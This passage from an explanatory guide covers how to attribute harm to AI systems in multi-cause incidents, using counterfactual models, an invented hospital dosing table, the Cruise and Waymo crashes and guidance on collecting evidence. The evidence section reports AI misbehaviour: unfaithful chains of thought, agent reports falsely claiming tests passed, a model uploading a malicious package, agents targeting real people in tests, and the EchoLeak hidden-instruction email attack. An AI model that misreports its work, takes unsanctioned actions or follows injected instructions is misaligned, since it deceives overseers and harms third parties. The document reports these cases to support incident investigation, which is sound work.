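# Attributing harm to AI systems when an incident has several interacting causes

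## What it means to give an AI system a share of a harm

Causal attribution means finding out which factors brought about an event and how much each of them mattered. Epidemiologists do it for diseases, accident investigators for crashes and climate scientists for heatwaves. For artificial intelligence (AI), the event is usually an incident, meaning an event or connected series of events in which an AI system played some part, however small, and harm occurred or nearly occurred. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) starts from a definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The definition covers any event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damage to property or the environment. Applying it already requires a judgement about causation, and the word "indirectly"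 makes the definition broad.

AI systems rarely cause harm on their own. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes the typical bad outcome as a combination of human habits, AI failures and poor oversight by someone else. Each of these can be a contributing cause, meaning that, given the other factors, the harm would not have happened without it, or would have been less likely or less severe. Because an incident can have many contributing causes, it is hard to say how much of the harm is attributable to the AI system.

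### Four questions

"How much was the AI to blame?" runs together four questions:

1. Was the AI system a cause of this harm?
2. How far did it raise the probability of such a harm?
3. How should the harm be divided among its causes?
4. Who should answer for it?

A headache example from *The Probability of Causation* (2017) shows the difference between causing a particular harm and raising the probability of such harms. If Ann has a headache and wonders whether aspirin would help, she can find out from a trial on other people. If she has already taken aspirin, her headache has gone away and she wonders whether the aspirin was the cause, the trial is much less useful, because the answer depends on what her headache would have done untreated, which nobody observed.

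This difference can decide a lawsuit. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a 2014 case in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, saying that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it had caused theirs (specific causation). The court found no general causation at the three lower doses and left the question open for the highest. In the two test cases, it held that nobody could establish specific causation, and Pfizer won. Dawid and Musio point out that in such a case we know the woman took the drug and fell ill. Only the relation between the two facts is uncertain, and data about groups are indirect evidence of it. An AI system's measured error rate is likewise indirect evidence of whether the system caused a particular person's injury.

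Even when the causes of a harm are known, the facts may not settle how to divide it among them. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay on genes and environment first published in 1974, illustrates the problem with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks gives each man's share. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin calls it absurd to compare the volumes of brick and mortar. He concludes that where causes interact, assigning quantities to the causes of a single event is conceptually impossible. If so, shares of a harm with interacting causes cannot be measured, but people can still agree on a rule for dividing it. A causal share is the part of a harm, or of its risk, that a stated rule assigns to one cause.

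*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of "responsible": being a cause, having a task or duty, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. On this account, liability and moral responsibility both require more than being a cause, though each requires that too. An AI system can be a cause, but it cannot be liable, because no legal system treats it as a person. Someone else has to be held responsible, and the person closest to the incident is the easiest to hold responsible. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. The driver had been negligent, but the engineering failures were also well documented.

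In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, and 36% of them put some fault on the AI system itself. When the researchers explained that the system could not bear fault, part of that blame often moved to the user or the victim, even though the causal facts had not changed. NHS England, which runs the English health service, advises patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause" at all because it worries that people will take it to mean blame. Porter and colleagues would prefer to keep the word and distinguish between its senses.

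### Counterfactuals and causal models

A counterfactual states what would have happened if one specified thing had been different. In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis took a cause to be something that makes a difference compared with what would have happened without it. Anglo-American courts use nearly the same idea in their but-for test. They ask whether the victim would have been harmed as she was "but for the defendant's action", in the wording of the encyclopedia's *Causation in the Law*.

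The test usually finds several causes, but people tend to notice one. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of a light switch. The light needs the switch, the power supply, the wiring and the bulb to come on, but people name the switch as the cause because it moved last. In an AI incident, the last to act may be a clinician pressing "confirm" or the model, and acting last doesn't give either a larger share of the harm.

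A structural causal model puts this reasoning into equations, each stating how one variable depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) works through a gas grill:

- Gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- Flame = gas level × igniter
- Cooking = flame × meat on the grill

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the other inputs are 0 or 1. With the knob at 3 and the rest at 1, cooking comes out at 3, which is well done. To find out what a low flame would have done, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and solve again. Cooking drops to 1, which is rare. The knob stays at 3 because this kind of change, called an intervention, affects only things that depend on the flame. Setting the flame by hand therefore shows what the flame does, whereas someone who merely saw a low flame might infer that the knob was down.

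The multiplication signs in those equations stand for interaction, the case in which the joint effect of several causes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Neither connecting the gas nor pressing the igniter cooks anything on its own. Interacting causes do not have to act at the same time. In an example from Rothman and Greenland, a head injury leaves a person unsteady, and years later it interacts with an icy path to cause a fall that breaks their hip. A software setting that somebody changed last spring can interact in the same way with what an AI system recommends today.

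### Where the but-for test goes wrong

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Had Suzy not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption. Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues, in *Actual Causality Canvas*, show how a definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deals with it. The definition lets the analyst hold some other facts fixed as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw counts as a cause. Holding facts fixed in a similar way doesn't make Billy's throw a cause.

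If both rocks had struck at the same instant, each hard enough to break the bottle, the break would have been overdetermined, meaning that each of several causes was enough on its own and removing any one would change nothing. *AUDITA* (2026), which sets out a method for auditing accidents among AI agents, includes such a case. Two agents send proposals to a dispatcher, which commands a robot, and an incident follows. The incident still happens if either proposal is changed alone, but not if both are changed. An investigator who varies one agent at a time therefore scores both at zero. The method in *AUDITA* treats the pair as the cause and gives each agent a responsibility of one half. If the dispatcher's command had drawn on only one proposal, the other agent would be in Billy's position and would score zero, so the result depends on a record of which proposals the command cited.

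The plain but-for test can fail to give a firm answer when an outcome depends on chance. Lewis imagined a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, which explodes if the counter clicks often enough within ten minutes. Someone turns a dial that makes the explosion far more likely, and the bomb goes off. Turning the dial was surely a cause, even though the bomb might have gone off anyway. Lewis instead asked whether the chance of the explosion would have been much lower without the act. Many AI errors also involve chance, since a language model can give the right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

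### An invented hospital case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A hospital uses an AI assistant that recommends drug doses. Sometimes it recommends a wrong dose (W). A clinician should check every recommendation but sometimes skips the check (C). The pharmacy software has a dose limit that should stop dangerous orders, but sometimes the limit is off (L).

| Factors present | Patients harmed per 1,000 orders |
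|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| W | 2 |
| C | 3 |
| L | 2 |
| W and C | 10 |
| W and L | 6 |
| C and L | 8 |
| W, C and L | 40 |

Suppose the three factors account for all the differences between the rows, so that the wards where the limit was off did not, for example, have sicker patients. For orders on which all three factors were present, correcting the dose would reduce the harm from 40 to 8 per 1,000, a drop of 80%. Restoring the check instead would reduce it to 6, a drop of 85%, and switching the limit back on would reduce it to 10, a drop of 75%. Removing any one factor removes most of the harm, and the three percentages add up to 240%.

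These percentages can add up to more than 100% because many of the harms needed more than one factor, and each harm is counted once for every factor it needed. Rothman and Greenland get the same result from made-up cancer rates in which, among people who both smoke and drink, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol. In the 1970s, government scientists proposed that up to 40% of cancer came from exposures at work, and critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most of the 100%. Rothman and Greenland argue that this reply fails because one case can have several causes, so the sum of such percentages has no upper limit. A vendor would make the same mistake by arguing that the skipped check explains 85% of the harm and so leaves at most 15% for the AI assistant.

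Published health statistics run into this as well. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, took five risk factors for death from oesophageal cancer from a global study and found that their shares summed to 115.8%. Their remedy is to give interactions portions of their own, which brings the total back to 100%. The same can be done by hand for the hospital:

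- The background risk is 1, and on their own W adds 1, C adds 2 and L adds 1. That makes 5.
- W and C together produce 10, where the background and their separate effects would give 4, so 6 harms need that pair. By the same subtraction 3 need W and L, and 4 need C and L. The running total is 18.
- The full combination produces 40, so the remaining 22 need all three.

More than half of the harm cannot be assigned to any single factor or pair of factors. Dividing those 22 among the three factors is the kind of problem that Lewontin said the facts cannot settle, so any split needs a rule, such as the Shapley value.

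The figure of 22 also rests on the assumptions that no factor ever protects a patient and that no harm was overdetermined. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, show why the second matters with an example of two imaginary people. One falls ill from either of two exposures, the other only from both together. When their outcomes are averaged, the effects of the exposures add up as if nobody had needed the combination. A table of rates, including the hospital's, can therefore hide interactions that cancel out.

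In the table, how far the AI system raised the probability of harm also depends on the safeguards. A wrong dose adds 1 harm per 1,000 orders (from 1 to 2) when the check is done and the limit is on, but 32 (from 8 to 40) when both safeguards are gone. Rothman and Greenland make the general point that the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are. A vendor that tested the assistant only with careful clinicians and working pharmacy software would find its errors nearly harmless, and would be right about that setting.

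The table is less conclusive about one particular patient harmed on an order with all three factors present. Eight patients in 1,000 would have come to harm without the wrong dose, but the table doesn't show which ones. Measures such as the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) and the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency (PN and PS) narrow this gap but require further assumptions. The table is no help in deciding who should answer for the harm, because it doesn't record who switched the limit off or whether the clinician had time to check.

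### The order of the work

Ibrahim and colleagues break causal analysis into building a model, filling in what actually happened and then querying it. They expect the analyst to revise the model, since no model is complete. The query depends on the purpose of the analysis. To determine liability, the analyst asks about people, including what they failed to do. For prevention, the analyst collects every set of causes that would have been enough to cause the harm, including those that played no part this time.

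An investigator at the hospital would first decide which harm to explain and choose a comparison case, because "without the AI system" could mean no assistant, a corrected assistant or a careful human working out the dose. She would then gather evidence, such as the assistant's logs, the order as the clinician saw it and the history of the limit setting. From this she can map the contributing causes, and she should expect to find some besides W, C and L. She can test them by replaying the recorded order with one thing changed, and estimate how much the wrong dose raised the risk. If someone needs shares, she divides the harm according to a stated rule. She also has to ask whether the assistant made the skipped check more likely, for instance by having been right the last five hundred times. If it did, part of the clinician's error traces back to the AI system. Courts and regulators then apply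 their own tests to decide what to do about her findings.

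## Choosing the harm to explain and the comparison to make

Before calculating anything, an investigator has to decide which harm to explain and what to compare the AI system's behaviour with. Either decision can change the answer completely.

### One crash, three harms

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane. A driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was coming up that lane. It hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

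Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted investigation by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. Exponent considered the incident too complex for a single root cause and analysed its stages separately:

| Harm to explain | The robotaxi's part | Would a reasonable human driver in its place have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Nissan's impact | None identified | Does not arise |
| The robotaxi's impact | It did not anticipate that she might enter its lane, which was a contributing factor | Probably not |
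| The dragging | Its software classed a frontal collision as a side collision, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop | Yes, an alert driver would have stopped to investigate |

In a report that Cruise released, the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have occurred but for the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calls this "narrowly true". Both the Nissan's impact and the robotaxi's pullover maneuver were but-for causes of the dragging. The day after the crash, Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging, so they were judging only part of the event that injured the pedestrian.

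Which causes an analysis includes also depends on when it starts. Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, begins several seconds earlier, when the woman was walking across the robotaxi's lane. During those 2.6 seconds, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. An analysis that starts when she landed in front of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before it hit her, takes the robotaxi's speed as given and so excludes that acceleration as a cause.

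Severity is the remaining part of the definition. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the robotaxi's impact. The actual command came 0.25 seconds before contact and reduced the speed by only 0.5 mph. Braking between those two times might have made the injuries less severe, though Exponent did not calculate by how much. A slightly late reaction may therefore be much better than a very late one if the harm is defined as the severity of her injuries, but no better if it is defined as the robotaxi hitting her.

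The hospital's investigator faces the same choices. Her table counts patients harmed, so it leaves out a wrong dose that a patient tolerated and puts a rash in the same column as a death. She could begin with the order, or she could begin earlier, with the day somebody switched off the dose limit, which would bring in more people and causes.

### Compared with what?

The investigator measures the AI system's effect against an alternative, called the comparison case. As before, among the hospital's orders with a skipped check and no dose limit, correcting a wrong dose would cut the harm from 40 patients per 1,000 to 8. Suppose clinicians calculating these doses by hand would have harmed 20, since people make dosing errors too. The attributable fraction is the share of the 40 that the alternative would have avoided.

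| Comparison case | Question it answers | Harmed per 1,000 | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected version (right dose) | What did this error do? | 8 | 80% |
| No AI (dosing by hand) | What did using the assistant on these orders do? | 20 | 50% |
| Earlier version that made the same error | What did the latest update do? | 40 | 0% |

All of these percentages are correct. A fourth comparison would be with a careful clinician. This differs from the comparison with dosing by hand, where the figure of 20 describes the hospital's actual clinicians, including tired ones. A careful clinician would presumably harm fewer, which would put the fraction above 50%.

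The 50% also doesn't show whether the hospital should have bought the assistant, because it concerns only orders on which the assistant was wrong. A system can have caused a particular injury and still be safer than what it replaced. If clinicians working by hand would harm 20 per 1,000 on every order of this kind, the assistant does less harm overall as long as fewer than 37.5% of its recommendations are wrong (the point at which its average reaches 20 per 1,000).

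A comparison with "no AI" needs to specify what would have happened instead. If the robotaxi's lane had been empty, the woman would not have been hit a second time, but the same would be true of any car. Comparing the robotaxi with a human driver in the same position is more useful. In the hospital, removing the assistant might also change whether the clinician checks the dose, so assuming the check would be skipped either way can miss part of the assistant's effect.

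Investigators can also switch comparisons partway through. Koopman accuses Exponent of doing this, with each standard suiting the behaviour under discussion. By his account, Exponent's narrative starts with the standard of a super-proficient robot that can safely accelerate towards a pedestrian, moves to an immature robot that cannot handle the unexpected, then to a reasonable human who could not have reacted in time, and then back to the immature robot.

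Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman as well, but that depends on whether a reasonable driver would have expected trouble from a pedestrian standing in moving traffic. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Exponent allowed a driver 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second of braking. For hazards that drivers expect, it gives a response time of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. A driver who responded that quickly to the Nissan's impact would have started braking at least 1.3 seconds before contact, well ahead of the 0.78-second limit.

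Exponent's conclusion about the robotaxi itself is harder to defend. Exponent wrote that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But by Exponent's own timings, the robotaxi could have reacted more than two seconds before the last moment when braking would have prevented the collision.

### Simulated drivers

With a reference-driver model, engineers can simulate what a human driver would have done instead of arguing about it. They reconstruct a crash, put a modelled driver in one of the cars and calculate whether that driver would have avoided it. Several such models exist, and *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) lists a Japanese one that appears in United Nations vehicle rules.

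The robotaxi company Waymo has its own model, called NIEON, of a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested Waymo's software against this model. All four authors worked at Waymo. They began with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results or why. The researchers then replaced human drivers with Waymo's simulated car and found 16 situations in which it had to brake hard or swerve because of something another road user did.

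They also ran NIEON in each of these. This modelled human driver starts to respond after a delay that depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent, then brakes, with or without swerving. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Compared with the original crashes, the software cut the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%.

NIEON is demanding in one respect, since Scanlon and colleagues say no real driver is so consistently attentive. But a difference of two collisions out of 16 is small. The test also used only crashes that human drivers had got into, so it provides little evidence about failures specific to automated cars, such as losing track of a pedestrian under the wheels.

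A more basic limit of the design is that it cannot show whether Waymo's software approached a danger too fast. NIEON takes over only once a conflict has begun, and until then it drives exactly as the software does. In one reconstruction, the original human had been driving just below the speed limit, while Waymo's car drove at the limit. NIEON started from the higher speed and had a slightly greater injury risk than the driver in the actual fatal crash. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the response to a conflict, and suggest another model for the driving that comes before it.

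This limit mattered in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind an SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo presented the difference as a safety benefit.

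NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, noted that the crash happened near a primary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that the right comparison is with a "careful and competent" driver, who would have slowed down before any child appeared. He told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

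Waymo's own figures suggest that a slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so with the same braking over the same distance, a car doing 15 mph instead of 17 would have stopped before it reached her. The car therefore made the injury less severe compared with NIEON, but it caused the collision compared with a driver going 2 mph slower. Koopman's standard is weak in a different way, because he gives no speed for the careful driver, so a critic can always imagine a slightly more careful one.

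A company that builds the comparison, sets its parameters and runs the simulation has many opportunities to steer the result in its favor. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo can make the test stricter or more lenient by changing NIEON's response time, which is roughly like choosing a different percentile of human drivers. The results may still be correct, but an outside investigator should be able to change the response time and the approach speed and check whether the conclusion still holds.

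### Definitions of harm

Some researchers have built the comparison into a formal definition of harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a causal model and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how well off it leaves the person. They add a default utility, meaning the level below which the person counts as badly off in that context. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

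- The person ends up below the default utility.
- The action caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Richens and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action as the comparison instead. They define harm as how much better off the person would have been if the default action had been taken, or zero if she would have been no better off. When what would have happened is uncertain, they average over the possibilities.

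The definitions can give different results for the same patient. A patient might be injured after the assistant's wrong recommendation when a correct one would have prevented the injury, but a clinician dosing by hand would also have injured her. Under Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition, the recommendation harmed her if the default is that patients leave uninjured and the model includes a correct recommendation as an alternative. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, it harmed her if the default action is a correct recommendation, but not if the default is dosing by hand.

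Over many orders, their definition gives figures that match the table. If an injury counts as a loss of 1, the expected harm is 32 per 1,000 orders against a correct recommendation and 20 against dosing by hand. (This assumes that a wrong dose never spares a patient whom the alternative would have injured.)

If the default is to drive like Exponent's reasonable human, the Cruise robotaxi's impact with the woman counts as little or no harm, because that driver would probably have hit her too. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition would count the late braking as harmful if the causal model allowed for earlier braking, whether or not a human could have braked that early.

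Richens and colleagues object that this definition is too broad, because an action can cause someone to end up below the default without being what anyone would call a harm. They also argue that a stricter version of it comes close to their own definition, except that it considers every possible default action and takes the one that makes the harm largest. A default action is useful to an investigator because it is concrete and others can dispute it. A default utility helps when the question is what a patient or pedestrian was entitled to expect. Both definitions leave the analyst to choose the default, and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern say the verdict depends heavily on that choice.

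### Justifying the choice

The comparison should depend on the decision that the finding will inform. An engineer repairing the assistant needs to compare it with a corrected version, while a hospital deciding whether to keep it needs to know what clinicians would do without it. If an update may have made things worse, the right comparison is an earlier version. To judge whether someone took enough care, an investigator needs to compare their actions with what a careful person would have done, and a court may insist on its own definition of a careful person.

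Any comparison should be with an alternative that could have happened at the time. Before seeing the results, the investigator should describe that alternative in writing, including when it starts to differ from the real events and what stays fixed. She should use the same alternative for every stage of the incident, or say where she changes it.

One comparison is enough when all the reasonable ones lead to the same conclusion, as they do for the Cruise dragging. An alert human driver would have stayed stopped, and so would a version of the robotaxi that correctly identified the collision as frontal. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024), waiting for confirmation from remote staff would also have prevented the dragging.

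The comparisons give different answers for the robotaxi's impact. The human driver in Exponent's analysis would probably have hit the woman, a robotaxi that braked the instant she landed would not have, and one that had slowed for the crosswalk might not have. An investigator should report all three results and the assumption behind each. In the hospital case, the investigator should report both the 80% and the 50%, because the 80% alone would not show readers that dosing by hand would have produced half of the same harm.

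## Collecting evidence that can support a causal claim

To work out what a correct dose would have done, the hospital's investigator needs to know what the assistant received, what it recommended, and what people and other software did next. Some of this information disappears within seconds, so she should start preserving records before she has a theory about the cause.

### What to preserve

Many AI incidents now involve agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as browsers and databases. For these, an investigator needs:

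- everything the model received, including any documents or search results that other software added to the user's request
- the model's outputs, both as it produced them and as the user saw them
- each tool call and its result, since a failed database query can look like a model error
- the exact model version and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), because either can change without users noticing
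- the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into the model's answers
- the system's permissions
- what people saw, approved, changed or skipped, with times
- the state of other software, such as whether the pharmacy's dose limit was on

Investigators can easily overlook an agent's permissions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* mentions an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and changed the system until it was unusable. Without that access, the same mistaken plan would have been harmless.

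Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the AI chips' memory disappear first, often before the next request. The full text that the software assembled for the model is usually lost when the request ends, unless someone logged it. Logs and document collections last longer, and the model's weights and training data last longest. Investigators can rarely recover the shortest-lived evidence afterwards, so logging has to be on before the incident.

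A copy of a system's state can look complete but omit something that affects a rerun. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of a test environment in 24 different states, restored each one and continued with a fixed procedure. When 5% of tool calls failed at random, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and when 20% failed, 20 did. The snapshots were identical to the saved states, but they did not include the random number generator's position. Saving it made all 24 runs match. The test did not use a language model and the divergences never changed the final result, so it is unclear how often such an omission would mislead a real investigation.

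The investigator also needs records of orders that went well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful attacks on agents in a set of safety tests arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the test tasks delivered their attacks that way, so the finding doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. Similarly, finding that the hospital's clinicians skipped the check on most of the harmful orders means little until the investigator knows how often they skip it when nothing goes wrong.

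### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code connecting the model to users and tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with false information. Cognitive errors, a term that does not imply a human-like mind, are visible failures to notice available information, understand it, choose well or carry out a good choice correctly.

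Suppose the hospital's assistant recommended more than twice the right dose because it used the wrong body weight. A new system prompt might have set the unit to kilograms on a ward where staff enter weights in pounds, which would be a system factor. Somebody might have mistyped the weight in the patient's record, which would be a contextual factor. Or the assistant might have received the right weight in the right unit and misread it. The recommended dose could be the same in all three cases, so the investigator needs the system prompt and patient data exactly as the assistant received them.

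Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, but in the framework they result from system and contextual factors, so an investigation that finds one still has to look for those factors. System factors can also interact. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. A useful change log therefore has to show which changes were live at the same time.

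Public information often isn't enough to separate the causes of an incident. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised the difference and followed them anyway. Investigators would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to determine which happened, and neither is public.

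### The model's account of its own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this text often leaves out what produced the answer. In one experiment, researchers added a hint to a question, and the models usually followed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the paper cites a warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

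The reasoning of newer models can also hide a human cause. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents tasks that included a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user. One agent described the user's idea as its own "gut feeling". In both models checked for this, an AI judge counted more than twice as many first-person claims to the suggested idea as in runs on the same tasks without the suggestion. Anyone who read only the reasoning would blame the agent's judgement and miss the user's bad advice.

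Conversely, the reasoning may contain a warning that the user never received. In simulated customer-service conversations, Wu and colleagues found that when three Gemini models recognised a problem in their reasoning, they failed to raise it with the customer in 23% to 34% of cases, depending on the model. A doubt about the dose in the assistant's reasoning is therefore not evidence that the clinician saw a warning.

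Agents' final reports have similar weaknesses. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with action logs from thousands of real coding sessions. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven, partly because reports are short. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The bigger problem for an investigator is that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed only searches through the test files. Asking a second model to check the reports didn't work well either. It accepted 66 of 99 claims as supported by the log, while a human reader accepted 36.

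A model's statements about its own beliefs need the same caution. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Anthropic, which made the model, concluded that there was clear evidence it was not in a simulation and that its actions were consistent with knowing this. To investigate further, Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious and observed what the model did.

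The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar difficulty. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had targeted real people and organisations during AISI's own tests in July 2026. AISI's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, identifies 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts. AISI could establish what the agents had done, but remained uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

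Stated reasoning can still be useful evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that such reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task, and other research showing that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A long dose calculation is probably more informative than a justification the assistant wrote afterwards. If the calculation uses a weight of 80 kg, the investigator should check where that number came from, then test whether changing it changes the dose. Vendors may well offer her the stated reasoning as the explanation, since 14 of 35 medical AI papers in a sample that Barez and colleagues examined relied on it to explain how the model worked.

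### Grading the evidence

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale that links each kind of claim to the evidence behind it. The scale was designed for systems in which several agents work together, but it can also be applied to the hospital.

| Tier | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A narrative pieced together from the log | Hypotheses only |
| E1 | A sealed log from one independent recorder, with proof that nobody altered it or removed entries | A description of what the log contains, and advice on repairs |
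| E2 | E1 plus counterfactual tests, with their margin of error | A claim about causation |
| E3 | E2 plus confirmation from independent recorders that different organisations control | A claim that names a responsible person or organisation |

The recorders are outside the agents' control and log every model call, tool use, message between agents, memory write and task handover. They also number the entries, so a deleted one leaves a gap. Ordinary tamper-proof storage can be used to verify that the entries it holds are unaltered, but not that the log is complete. The agent's account of its reasoning is recorded as the agent's output, and the investigator is not allowed to use it as evidence of what caused what.

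Under HANSARD, the highest tier an investigation can reach depends on what the deployer set up before the incident, and later work cannot make up for missing preparation. Without sealed recording, every finding stays at E0. Sealed recording makes E1 and E2 possible if the deployer has also arranged to save what a rerun needs. E3 requires standing agreements with the other organisations. The deployer also publishes a signed list of what it will record, so a court can distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing.

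This rule is clearly right about information that nobody recorded, but it seems too strict about ordinary logs. If the hospital's unsealed log and a separate pharmacy record show the same dose at the same minute, the matching records are much better evidence than a narrative, yet the scale puts both the records and the narrative at E0.

The proposal is also untested, and Sardianos and colleagues describe it as an architecture rather than a working system. They leave open whether organisations could practically run it at normal operating speeds, and they say their largest gap is how to determine when a rerun is valid. The recorders would also miss anything that happened through unmonitored channels.

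### When other people hold the records

The hospital, the assistant's vendor, the model provider and the pharmacy software company may each hold part of the evidence, and whoever was affected first often can't get the best evidence about the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of an invented financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model provider can examine the training data and link the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm can use its prompts, documents and tool records to explain the behaviour with medium confidence. An outside regulator sees the harmful outputs but can't tell whether the model or its inputs were at fault.

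The provider may have updated or retired the model before an investigation begins, and a version name helps only if it still refers to the same model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, timestamped record linking each output to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it, but the field has no established way to provide one. If a closed service changes without notice and the investigator cannot estimate what the original system would have done, Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim.

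Logs may also expire. As of May 2025, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, with longer periods for some cases. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. The European Union's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for logs kept by users of high-risk systems, which is short compared with most litigation. On the first day, the investigator should therefore ask every company involved to preserve its records, even if she doesn't yet know which records matter.

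Companies may refuse to hand over records that contain trade secrets or personal data. *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes letting companies remove secrets under a signed statement, so that an auditor can still verify the rest. Sardianos and colleagues propose that each company continuously publish cryptographic fingerprints of its logs and disclose the contents only under legal process. The fingerprints are easy to keep for years and can show that a log is authentic, but they can't be used to recover a log the company has deleted.

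The company under investigation often controls the main record, and it can mislead people without altering that record, as Cruise did by showing reporters a video that stopped before the dragging. An investigator should look for a second record from someone with different interests. In the hospital case, the pharmacy company has little reason to protect the assistant's vendor, but it has a strong reason to deny that its own dose limit failed.

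### What the hospital investigator needs

| Record | Claim she cannot support without it |
|---|---|
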